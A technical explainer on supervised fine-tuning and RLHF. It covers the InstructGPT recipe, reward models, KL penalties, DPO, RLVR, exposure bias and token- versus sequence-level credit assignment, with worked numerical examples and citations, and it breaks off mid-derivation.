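# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback: what each does and what the evidence shows

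## The two kinds of training that follow pretraining

Developers train large language models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The result is called a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Two forms of post-training turned base models into chat assistants. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the kind that people prefer more likely.

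A base model continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation of a question. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as if the text were a quiz. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives this example and also prints output from a real base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of both terms in office, then stops. Both outputs give the right name first, so the visible effect of post-training in this case was to change the form of the answer.

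### The terms, on one example

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every possible response to a prompt such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". The model is a policy when viewed as a rule that gives each response a probability.

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an example answer, such as five numbered suggestions that a contractor wrote for the career prompt. SFT trains the model to predict the tokens of that answer. For a comparison, someone reads two responses to the same prompt, such as one with five specific ideas and one with seven vague ones, and marks which is better. They don't have to write an answer or say what the best one would be.

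A reward model is trained on many such judgements to take a prompt and a whole response and return a single number, the score. Training raises the score for responses that people chose and lowers it for those they rejected. In RLHF, the policy writes new responses to the career prompt, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so optimising the policy for the score without limit can produce responses that score well but read badly. Developers therefore usually keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, and penalise the policy for drifting away from it. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on the order in which the two are compared.

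### The InstructGPT recipe

The standard form of this procedure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Others had already used the method on video games and text summarisation, and this work extended it to whatever customers typed. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, provided the human input.

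The first step was SFT. OpenAI's customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so the contractors had to write most of the prompts as well as the answers. They made up some prompts freely, based others on uses that customers had named when applying for access, and wrote others as an instruction with several worked examples. The researchers turned each instruction of this last kind into several training items by sampling different examples, so there were fewer distinct tasks than items. The answers were short, and half of those written for the contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

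To provide training data for the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,207 prompts produced at least 199,000 comparisons. Most of the responses came from SFT models, and some came from policies that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter SFT model altered to output one number. It scored responses even for the largest policy, because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

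In the last step, the researchers drew a customer's prompt at random, let the policy respond, scored the response with the reward model and updated the policy with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The reward model replaced the contractors, so nobody labelled anything at this stage. A penalty at every token kept the policy close to the SFT model. The final InstructGPT models also received some ordinary pretraining updates during this step, to offset drops in performance on public benchmarks.

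| Training set | Prompts | Written by contractors | Sent by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors again compared responses to grade the models. These comparisons give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT's responses more often than those of a GPT-3 model over a hundred times its size.

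Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the data. Error on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass, but they kept training because it improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. They then chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, so human preferences had already influenced the "SFT only" baseline in their comparison with RLHF.

### Drawing out and shaping

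The usual account is that SFT elicits, or draws out, what the base model can already do, while RLHF shapes the model's preferences among the answers it could give. Lambert divides the work similarly, with SFT teaching format and the basis of instruction-following, and preference training working on style and on tastes that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. The idea that SFT elicits existing abilities predates Lambert's account. In a reply to rpglover64's forum question *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (2023), Jozdien argued that base GPT-3 could already follow instructions and needed only a simple prompt to do so. Later that year, *LIMA*, by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, gave the idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later training mainly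 selects a format.

Even those who write most about this account differ in how far they support it. Lambert adopts an "elicitation theory" that covers all of post-training, including RLHF, but rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis. He expects the elicitation theory to hold in future only for light training, because of the growing scale of reinforcement learning. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million spent on pretraining its base model, and the share has been growing since. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT in RLHF pipelines as a way to *inject* general knowledge, nearly the opposite of eliciting it.

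The account bundles several claims, and they can fail separately:

1. SFT adds little knowledge or ability. If so, a base model with a well-chosen prompt, or with many attempts at a problem, should already match the fine-tuned one.
2. A small number of demonstrations is enough. Zhou and colleagues drew this as a corollary and used 1,000. Gains should then level off early on hard tasks as well as in chat.
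3. RLHF changes which answers a model gives and leaves the set of problems it can solve about as it was.
4. The difference comes from the training method and not from the data. Imitating the preferred answers should then fail to do what training on comparisons does.
5. SFT has to come first. For reinforcement learning on mathematics this is already doubtful, since developers now run it directly on base models and see reasoning scores rise.

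Post-training can make a model's judgements much better or much worse even when it adds no knowledge. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. For statements containing a negation, the classifiers could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed this by eliciting what they already represented. The internal states also held information about whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models' answers did not use it, and post-training made those answers worse on average. In the two models with published checkpoints for each stage, the decline happened during SFT.

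### The stages in 2025 and 2026

Few developers now follow the 2022 recipe unchanged. Preference fine-tuning, which means any training on comparisons, often uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of compared responses, without a separate reward model or sampling new responses. The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. The Tülu 3 project introduced the name RLVR in late 2024.

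The Allen Institute for AI has published every step of one such pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Lambert is one of the paper's many authors, so it and his textbook are not independent sources. The SFT set for the larger Olmo 3 model holds 2,253,916 examples, about 177 times as many as InstructGPT's, and other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the reasoning and the answers. DPO used 200,000 pairs of responses that no one judged. Instead, the team took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family, assuming that the larger model would usually do better. The RLVR stage had 104,869 prompts. Programs checked mathematics, code and whether responses followed explicit constraints, but for general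 chat, about a fifth of the prompts, another language model scored each response between 0 and 1, so a good deal of this stage still depended on judgement.

The Olmo team also used the middle stage, preference training, to raise ability, whereas earlier work, Ettinger and colleagues note, treated it mainly as a way to match human values. They started from a development model of 7 billion parameters with an average benchmark score of 70.3. Further SFT on the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, each paired with a weaker one, raised it to 72.9. This suggests that the method matters as well as the data, though DPO also had the rejected responses to learn from. It also suggests that preference training can do more than match people's tastes. The effect of *human* comparisons remains open, because these pairs reflect a gap in competence between two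 models rather than anyone's preference.

Olmo 3's developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the last part of base training. An ability that SFT seems to draw out of such a base model may be there because the developers put it there for SFT to draw out, so the phrase "already in the base model" means less than it did for GPT-3.

Other developers arrange the stages differently. In Lambert's account of DeepSeek R1, a first round of SFT was followed by large-scale RLVR. The developers then filtered that model's outputs into about 800,000 examples for a second round of SFT, and finished with reinforcement learning that used both checked answers and preference reward models. When Olmo 3 is trained to imitate text from R1 during SFT, it picks up behaviour that R1 learned through reinforcement learning. Comparing "SFT" with "RL" in current models therefore often means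 comparing two ways a model can acquire behaviour from the same reinforcement learning.

Many 2026 recipes end with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which developers train several specialists, typically through SFT and reinforcement learning in one field each, and then merge them into one student. As *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) explains, the student writes a response, the system routes the prompt to the specialist for its field, and that specialist's probability for each token of the response becomes the training signal. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) distinguishes this method from ordinary imitation because the teacher writes no answer for the student to copy. The student gets a signal for each token, as in SFT, but on text it wrote itself, as in RLHF. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve such specialists, and *Beam Model Technical Report*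 (2026) describes two, one for agentic tasks and one for alignment.

The two reports also describe different purposes for SFT, whose role depends partly on how much developers choose to include in it. Beam's developers keep it short, using it to set response formats and introduce some reasoning, and leave it to reinforcement learning to develop the abilities. Solar's developers use it to train the full range of reasoning and agent tasks.

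In the open recipes, people mostly supply prompts, while models write the demonstrations and make the comparisons. It is harder to say whether this holds for the leading commercial systems because, as Lambert points out, their developers have not released full training details.

### What carries over to RLHF

Much of the recent evidence on "SFT versus RL" comes from methods that share some parts with RLHF and lack others.

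| Method | Source of the signal | Separate reward model | New samples from the policy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations by people or models | No | No |
| RLHF | Human comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Comparisons by people or models | No | No |
| RLVR | A program that checks the answer | No | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Token probabilities from teacher models | No | Yes |

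Training on new samples from the current policy is called on-policy, and training on a fixed dataset is called offline. RLVR and RLHF are both on-policy. A finding that depends on sampling from the current policy, such as how much a model forgets when it learns from its own outputs, has a fair chance of applying to both. A finding about ability is less likely to apply to both. RLVR rewards only correct answers, so one would expect it to improve problem-solving, whereas human comparisons also reward tone, length and tact. The two also differ in how the reward can go wrong. Ouyang and colleagues added their KL penalty because a policy can over-optimise a learned reward model. The Olmo team dropped the penalty and reports no such problem, but most of its rewards came from programs, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF could do without the penalty.

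DPO, like RLHF, uses comparisons between responses. When people made those comparisons, a DPO experiment shows what a model can learn from human preferences, but it cannot show what happens when the model being trained keeps producing new responses and a reward model has to score text unlike any that people have ranked.

Reinforcement learning with a language model as judge is the method most similar to RLHF in its mechanics, because both train on new samples from the model and use a fallible score. Researchers can use it in place of RLHF to study optimisation, but not to learn what people want or how much they disagree, because the scores come only from the judge model.

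## What each method optimises: single tokens and whole responses

SFT and RLHF are often distinguished by the size of the unit each works on, which describes their feedback better than their mathematics. Lambert calls SFT "a per-token update" and contrasts it with RLHF, which tunes completions at the level of the response. In SFT, a demonstration supplies the right next token at every position, while in RLHF a reward model returns one number for the whole answer. But both methods change the log-probability of whole responses, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of their tokens.

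### The SFT loss

A language model writes from left to right, so the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ that it gives to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product of next-token probabilities. SFT minimises the negative logarithm of each of those probabilities along the demonstration. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, which gives

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

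where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before it. Suppose a demonstration has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The token losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.609, and they add up to 2.408. The whole answer has a probability of 0.09, and the negative logarithm of 0.09 is also 2.408. The middle of the equation is a per-token loss, the right-hand side is the likelihood of a sequence, and they are the same number.

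Developers often divide the loss by the number of tokens. This changes the weight of long answers relative to short ones, but the identity still holds for any single answer. The loss on a prompt is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the answers to that prompt in the data, which is 1 if there is only one answer.

### The reward model and the RLHF objective

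The reward model $r(x, y)$ learns from pairs in which people preferred a response $y_w$ to a response $y_l$. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap between two underlying scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

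The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. A one-point gap between two responses' scores means people choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a two-point gap means 88%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The assumption that each response has a single underlying score fits poorly when people disagree for good reasons.

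RLHF then looks for the policy with the highest expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that this penalty guards against over-optimising the reward model and also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

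A response is a series of discrete choices, so the training program can't differentiate the reward directly with respect to the model's parameters. It estimates the slope from samples instead. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, set out the simplest version, known as REINFORCE:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

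The policy generates a response, and the update makes that response more likely if its penalised reward $R$ is above the baseline $b$ and less likely if it is below. The baseline can be a running average of past rewards. Subtracting it makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

SFT also uses the term $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is again a sum over tokens. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary SFT as the case in which every reward is +1 and the text comes from a fixed source that doesn't depend on the model. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a policy gradient with a constant weight of 1 and a baseline of zero. In these terms, the basic RLHF update is the SFT update with a different weight, applied to text from a different source.

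### What the RLHF objective aims at

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which one can find by rewriting it. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting into the objective gives

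$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

The sum is easy to compute when there are only three possible responses. Suppose the model can give only a vague answer (A), a passable one (B) or a specific one (C) to the request for ideas about regaining enthusiasm for a career. Let $\beta = 1$.

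| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | RLHF optimum | SFT on a demonstration of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 1 |

RLHF shifts the reference distribution towards the better answers but leaves the vague one with nearly a fifth of the probability. Response B loses a little probability, even though its reward is above the reference model's average of 0.7, because C gains so much. SFT moves towards putting all the probability on C.

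Under the RLHF objective, the SFT solution scores lower than the untrained reference model. It puts all the probability on C, which earns the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 0.39. The reference model scores 0.70, and the optimum scores 1.03, from an expected reward of 1.35 minus a penalty of 0.32. This ranking depends on $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF optimum gives C more than 99.9% of the probability and nearly coincides with the SFT solution.

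SFT and RLHF would also have the same optimum if contractors wrote demonstrations of A, B and C in the proportions 18, 29 and 53. The methods therefore disagree in this example because they have different targets, not because they optimise different units of text.

### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

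$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. With the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is an implied reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

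$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the three-response example, the log of the ratio of new to old probability at the optimum is 0.97 for C and −0.03 for B. The difference is 1, which matches the difference between their rewards. DPO therefore trains a reward model in the form of a policy, so the policy is ready when training ends.

The derivation assumes that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent the optimum. It shows that DPO and RLHF share a target, but not that they reach it equally well from a limited set of comparisons. However, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods end at the same policy under idealised conditions.

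### Four differences behind one phrase

"Token-level versus sequence-level" covers four differences that don't have to occur together: where the training text comes from, how bad responses are treated, how credit is divided within a response, and the direction of the KL divergence. In RAFT, for instance, the model generates several responses, as in RLHF, and a reward model picks the best, but the model then trains on that response with the ordinary SFT loss.

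| Method | Text used in training | Pushes down particular responses | Weight on tokens within a response | KL direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed demonstrations | No | Equal | Forward |
| RAFT | The model's own best samples | No | Equal | Forward, towards the chosen samples |
| DPO | Fixed pairs | Yes | Equal | Forward, on the comparisons |
| RLHF with PPO | The model's own samples | Yes | Varies by token | Reverse |

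**The source of the text.** SFT and DPO are offline, training on text collected in advance, while RLHF is on-policy, training on fresh samples from the model. Those samples change the model on average only if they earn different rewards. If every sample earned the same reward, the average update would be zero, because raising the probability of each response in proportion to how often the model already writes it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Swamy and colleagues use this fact to prove that one version of SPIN, which contrasts demonstrations with fresh samples from the model, has the same expected gradient as plain SFT.

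**Bad responses.** Probabilities add up to 1, so when SFT makes one response more likely, it makes the others less likely, regardless of their quality. Suppose each of the three responses in the example has one adjustable number behind its probability. The first SFT step on C changes these numbers by −0.5 for A, −0.3 for B and +0.8 for C, so the numbers for A and B fall in proportion to how likely those responses were. The first RLHF step changes them by −0.35, +0.09 and +0.26. It raises B, the passable answer, and lowers A, the vague one, which requires information about A and B that a demonstration of C doesn't contain.

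Ahmadian and colleagues came close to isolating this difference by comparing RAFT with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which uses the average score of the other samples for the same prompt as each sample's baseline. Both methods used the same number of samples and the same reward models, trained on human comparisons. RAFT trained only on the best sample, while RLOO made samples that scored above their baseline more likely and the others less likely. With two samples per prompt, RLOO's win rate averaged 61.3% over three combinations of model and dataset, against 56.1% for RAFT. With four samples, the averages were 61.9% and 59.5%. GPT-4 judged the responses in place of people, so the win rates measure agreement with its preferences, but the worse samples evidently carried useful information.

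An update that keeps lowering the probability of old bad responses can ruin the model, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that removing negative examples avoids this by giving the objective an upper bound, but also keeps the policy closer to the source of the data. DPO weights each update by how wrongly the policy currently ranks the pair of responses. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting in their original DPO experiments, the language model could degenerate.

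DPO can also make the responses that people preferred less likely. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which can widen while the probability of both falls. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) explain why in *From r to Q*. Averaged over text from the reference model, the log-ratio of the new policy to the reference equals minus a KL divergence, so it falls below zero as soon as the two models differ. Developers commonly make the reference model by running SFT on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble its typical output and become less likely too. In the paper's experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both responses declined when SFT came first but showed little trend without it. The lost probability goes to responses outside the preference data, which no one has compared.

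**Credit within a response.** One sentence in a 200-word answer may be false, but SFT gives equal weight to every token of a demonstration, and the simplest form of RLHF gives every token of a sample the same reward. Some methods reward parts of a response separately, and the usual contrast between token-level SFT and response-level RLHF fits these methods least well.

**Forward and reverse KL.** Minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising $\text{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \pi)$, called the forward KL because the data come first. It averages over the data, so it heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything that occurs there. The RLHF objective, as shown above, minimises the reverse KL, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, in which the policy comes first. It averages over the policy's outputs and penalises those that the target $\pi^*$ makes unlikely. Swamy and colleagues prove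 this for policies of any form, and describe RLHF as fitting a reward model to the comparisons by forward KL, then fitting a policy to the reward model by reverse KL.

The direction of the KL divergence affects where the model ends up only when the model can't match its target exactly. Suppose the target gives two good answers 49% each and a bad answer 2%, and the model has only two options: an even spread over all three, or 96% on one good answer and 2% on each of the others. The forward KL is 0.32 for the even spread and 1.24 for the concentrated option, so minimising it selects the even spread, which produces the bad answer a third of the time. The reverse KL is 0.68 for the even spread and 0.58 for the concentrated option, so minimising it selects the concentrated option, which produces the bad answer and the other good answer only 2% of the time each.

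### Exposure bias

During SFT the model predicts each token after a correct beginning, because the preceding tokens come from the demonstration. In use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) calls the effect of this mismatch exposure bias. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) uses a separate term, error propagation, for the supposed consequence: an early mistake leaves the model in an unfamiliar context, where it makes more mistakes. Jiang and colleagues connect SFT to the same problem in robotics, where a machine that copies an expert's actions drifts into situations the expert never met.

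An early remedy was to mix some of the model's own words into the training text while keeping the original answer as the target. This causes problems when the model's words no longer line up with the original answer. If the demonstration is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is the demonstration's fifth word, so the model is trained to write "walk" again. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores the text the model wrote and does not need a correct token at each position.

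If, as a simplification, each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has a $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, chance of containing no errors. For a 1,000-token answer, the chance is about 0.004%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and in text they may not be. Suppose that 80% of answers contain no errors and the remaining 20% have an error rate of 5% per token. The average rate is still 1%, but four answers in five are clean. Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue instead that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and carry a serious risk of error, while the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. Their argument also depends on the premise that the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text, because concentrating the risk in fewer tokens does not by itself produce more clean answers.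 If 20 of the 200 tokens carry all the risk and the average rate stays at 1%, each of those 20 has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the answer is clean only 12% of the time. A follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), re-examines the evidence most often cited for steep decay and finds that the fall in accuracy depends mainly on the structure of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, rather than on the number of tokens as such.

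Errors may also be recoverable. A writer can correct a slip in the next sentence, and language models can do something similar, although the formal treatment in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that models recovered after bad beginnings. The mismatch reduced quality, but only to a limited extent, and the effect didn't grow with the length of the beginning. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. It counts a model's errors beyond the minimum expected without accumulation and finds that errors do accumulate. It also reports that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, fails to detect this accumulation. The disagreement is partly over what to measure. Both studies concern models trained to predict text,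 and both date from before chat assistants became common.

There is also a theoretical reply, and it rests on the identity at the start of this section's mathematics. Because the SFT loss is the likelihood of a whole sequence, minimising it fits the distribution of whole sequences. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a bound on the distance between the distribution of an expert's sequences and that of a model trained with this loss:

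$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ the trained model, $n$ the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies under consideration and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. The bound doesn't include sequence length, but length can still affect it through $|\Pi|$ if longer tasks require a larger set of policies. The bound also requires that the expert be among the candidate policies. Within these limits, training token by token doesn't necessarily make errors compound.

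RLHF removes the mismatch because the policy trains on its own partial responses. It is less clear that this explains RLHF's benefits. The classic argument for training a learner on its own behaviour is that it sees its mistakes and learns to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies directly to language models, which can only add tokens and can't go back unless developers give them a way to.

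### One score, many tokens

PPO, the algorithm in the InstructGPT recipe, treats each token as a separate action even though the reward model scores only the finished response. PPO adds that score at the last token, and the earlier tokens receive only their share of the KL penalty. It divides the credit among tokens by training a second network, the value function, to predict the final score from an unfinished response. A token gets credit if it raises the prediction and blame if it lowers it. A setting called $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much PPO relies on these predictions versus the actual final score.

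Take a response of three sentences, and treat each sentence as one action to keep the numbers few. The value function predicts a score of 0.6 before the response starts, 0.9 after a good first sentence and 0.4 after a false second one. The final score is 0.5. Leaving out the KL penalty, the weights are:

| Sentence | Prediction before | Prediction or score after | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | Whole response as one action |
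|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Second (false) | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

With $\lambda = 0$, training makes the false sentence less likely and the good ones more likely. If the whole response counts as one action, with a baseline of 0.6, training makes all three sentences slightly less likely. Dividing the credit more finely is better if the predictions are accurate, but inaccurate predictions make it misleading.

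Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF need not treat each token as a separate action. They reason that adding a token to a text has a fully predictable result and no reward arrives before the end, so the whole response can be treated as one action with one reward. They tested this with models of about 7 billion parameters on summaries and dialogue. Reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$, which made training rely more on the value function. Their most direct test compared REINFORCE, which treats the response as one action, with a policy gradient that treats each token as an action and uses a learned baseline. REINFORCE had the higher win rates, at 70.7% versus 70.4% on summaries, 37.9% versus 36.4% on dialogue with a Pythia model, and 55.3% versus 52.3% on dialogue with a Llama model.

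PPO itself did much worse in the last setting, at 32.0%, but its responses there averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE. Poor tuning could explain this result, so the narrower comparison is better evidence. It suggests that dividing credit among tokens did not help with short answers, though it may help with long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can spoil hundreds of tokens.

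DPO's loss is defined on whole responses, but it also implies a reward for each token. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over tokens, so the reward implied by a DPO policy splits into token rewards of $\beta \log \big(\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can express any preferences that some set of token rewards could produce, provided that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on the summed rewards and both responses start from the same prompt. At the optimum, each token's implied reward equals the token's own reward plus the change it makes in the best penalised score still attainable, a score that PPO's value function is meant to estimate.

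The theorem concerns what a policy can express, and doesn't guarantee that training on a finite set of whole-response comparisons will find the right division of reward among tokens. The evidence on that point is only illustrative. The researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The implied rewards of a DPO model trained on human comparisons changed for the altered words and stayed about the same for the rest. The researchers call the result qualitative and ask for larger studies.

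Developers have also moved in the other direction, from tokens to sequences. In large reinforcement learning runs, the policy writes a big batch of responses and developers then update it several times, so by the later updates it differs from the policy that wrote them. Algorithms correct for this with an importance ratio, the new probability divided by the old. GRPO, a popular algorithm, gives every token in a response the same credit, based on how the response scored against others for the same prompt, but computes a separate ratio for each token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that these ratios add noise that builds up over long responses and can make training collapse. They hold that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", so their algorithm, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean. In a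 two-token response with ratios of 2 and 0.5, GRPO weights the tokens by those numbers and GSPO weights both by 1.

On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rewards from a verifier and no human comparisons (RLVR), GSPO trained stably and reached better results than GRPO for the same computation. It is not yet clear why. Besides using sequence-level ratios, GSPO discards whole responses, instead of single tokens, when the policy has moved too far. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that keeping this rule while dropping the sequence-level ratios gave nearly the same learning curves.

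*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that GSPO's single ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit, and *HISPO* (2026) objects that the ratio treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit. The first objection isn't quite fair to GSPO, because GRPO's token ratios measure how far the policy has moved since it generated a token, not how much that token contributed to the score. GSPO's gradient is also still a sum over tokens, and "sequence-level" describes the weights in that sum.

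### SFT rewritten as reinforcement learning

If the gradients of SFT and RLHF differ only in their weights, one can try to describe SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. Two attempts to do this have led to new training methods, but they prove different results.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective. The setting is one in which a response earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the training data are the successes from some source $q$. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the steps. Write the policy's success rate as an average over the source, with each response weighted by $u = \pi(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$. This requires that the source be able to produce everything the policy can. Then apply the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$:

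$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[u R] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[(1 + \log u) R\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[R \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The last expectation is the SFT objective on the successful responses, so raising it raises a lower bound on the success rate. The bound equals the success rate only when the policy matches the source. If C is the only success in the three-response example and the reference model is the source, the success rate and the bound are both 0.2 before training. When SFT has moved all the probability to C, the success rate is 1 but the bound is only 0.52. Qin and Springenberg add importance weights to the SFT loss to tighten the bound, and report better results than with ordinary SFT on curated data. Their proof supports SFT on filtered data as a sensible approximation to reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure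 reward. In this form, the result doesn't cover a reward learned from human comparisons, because such a reward has many values.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, give an exact identity in place of a bound. For a demonstration $y^*$,

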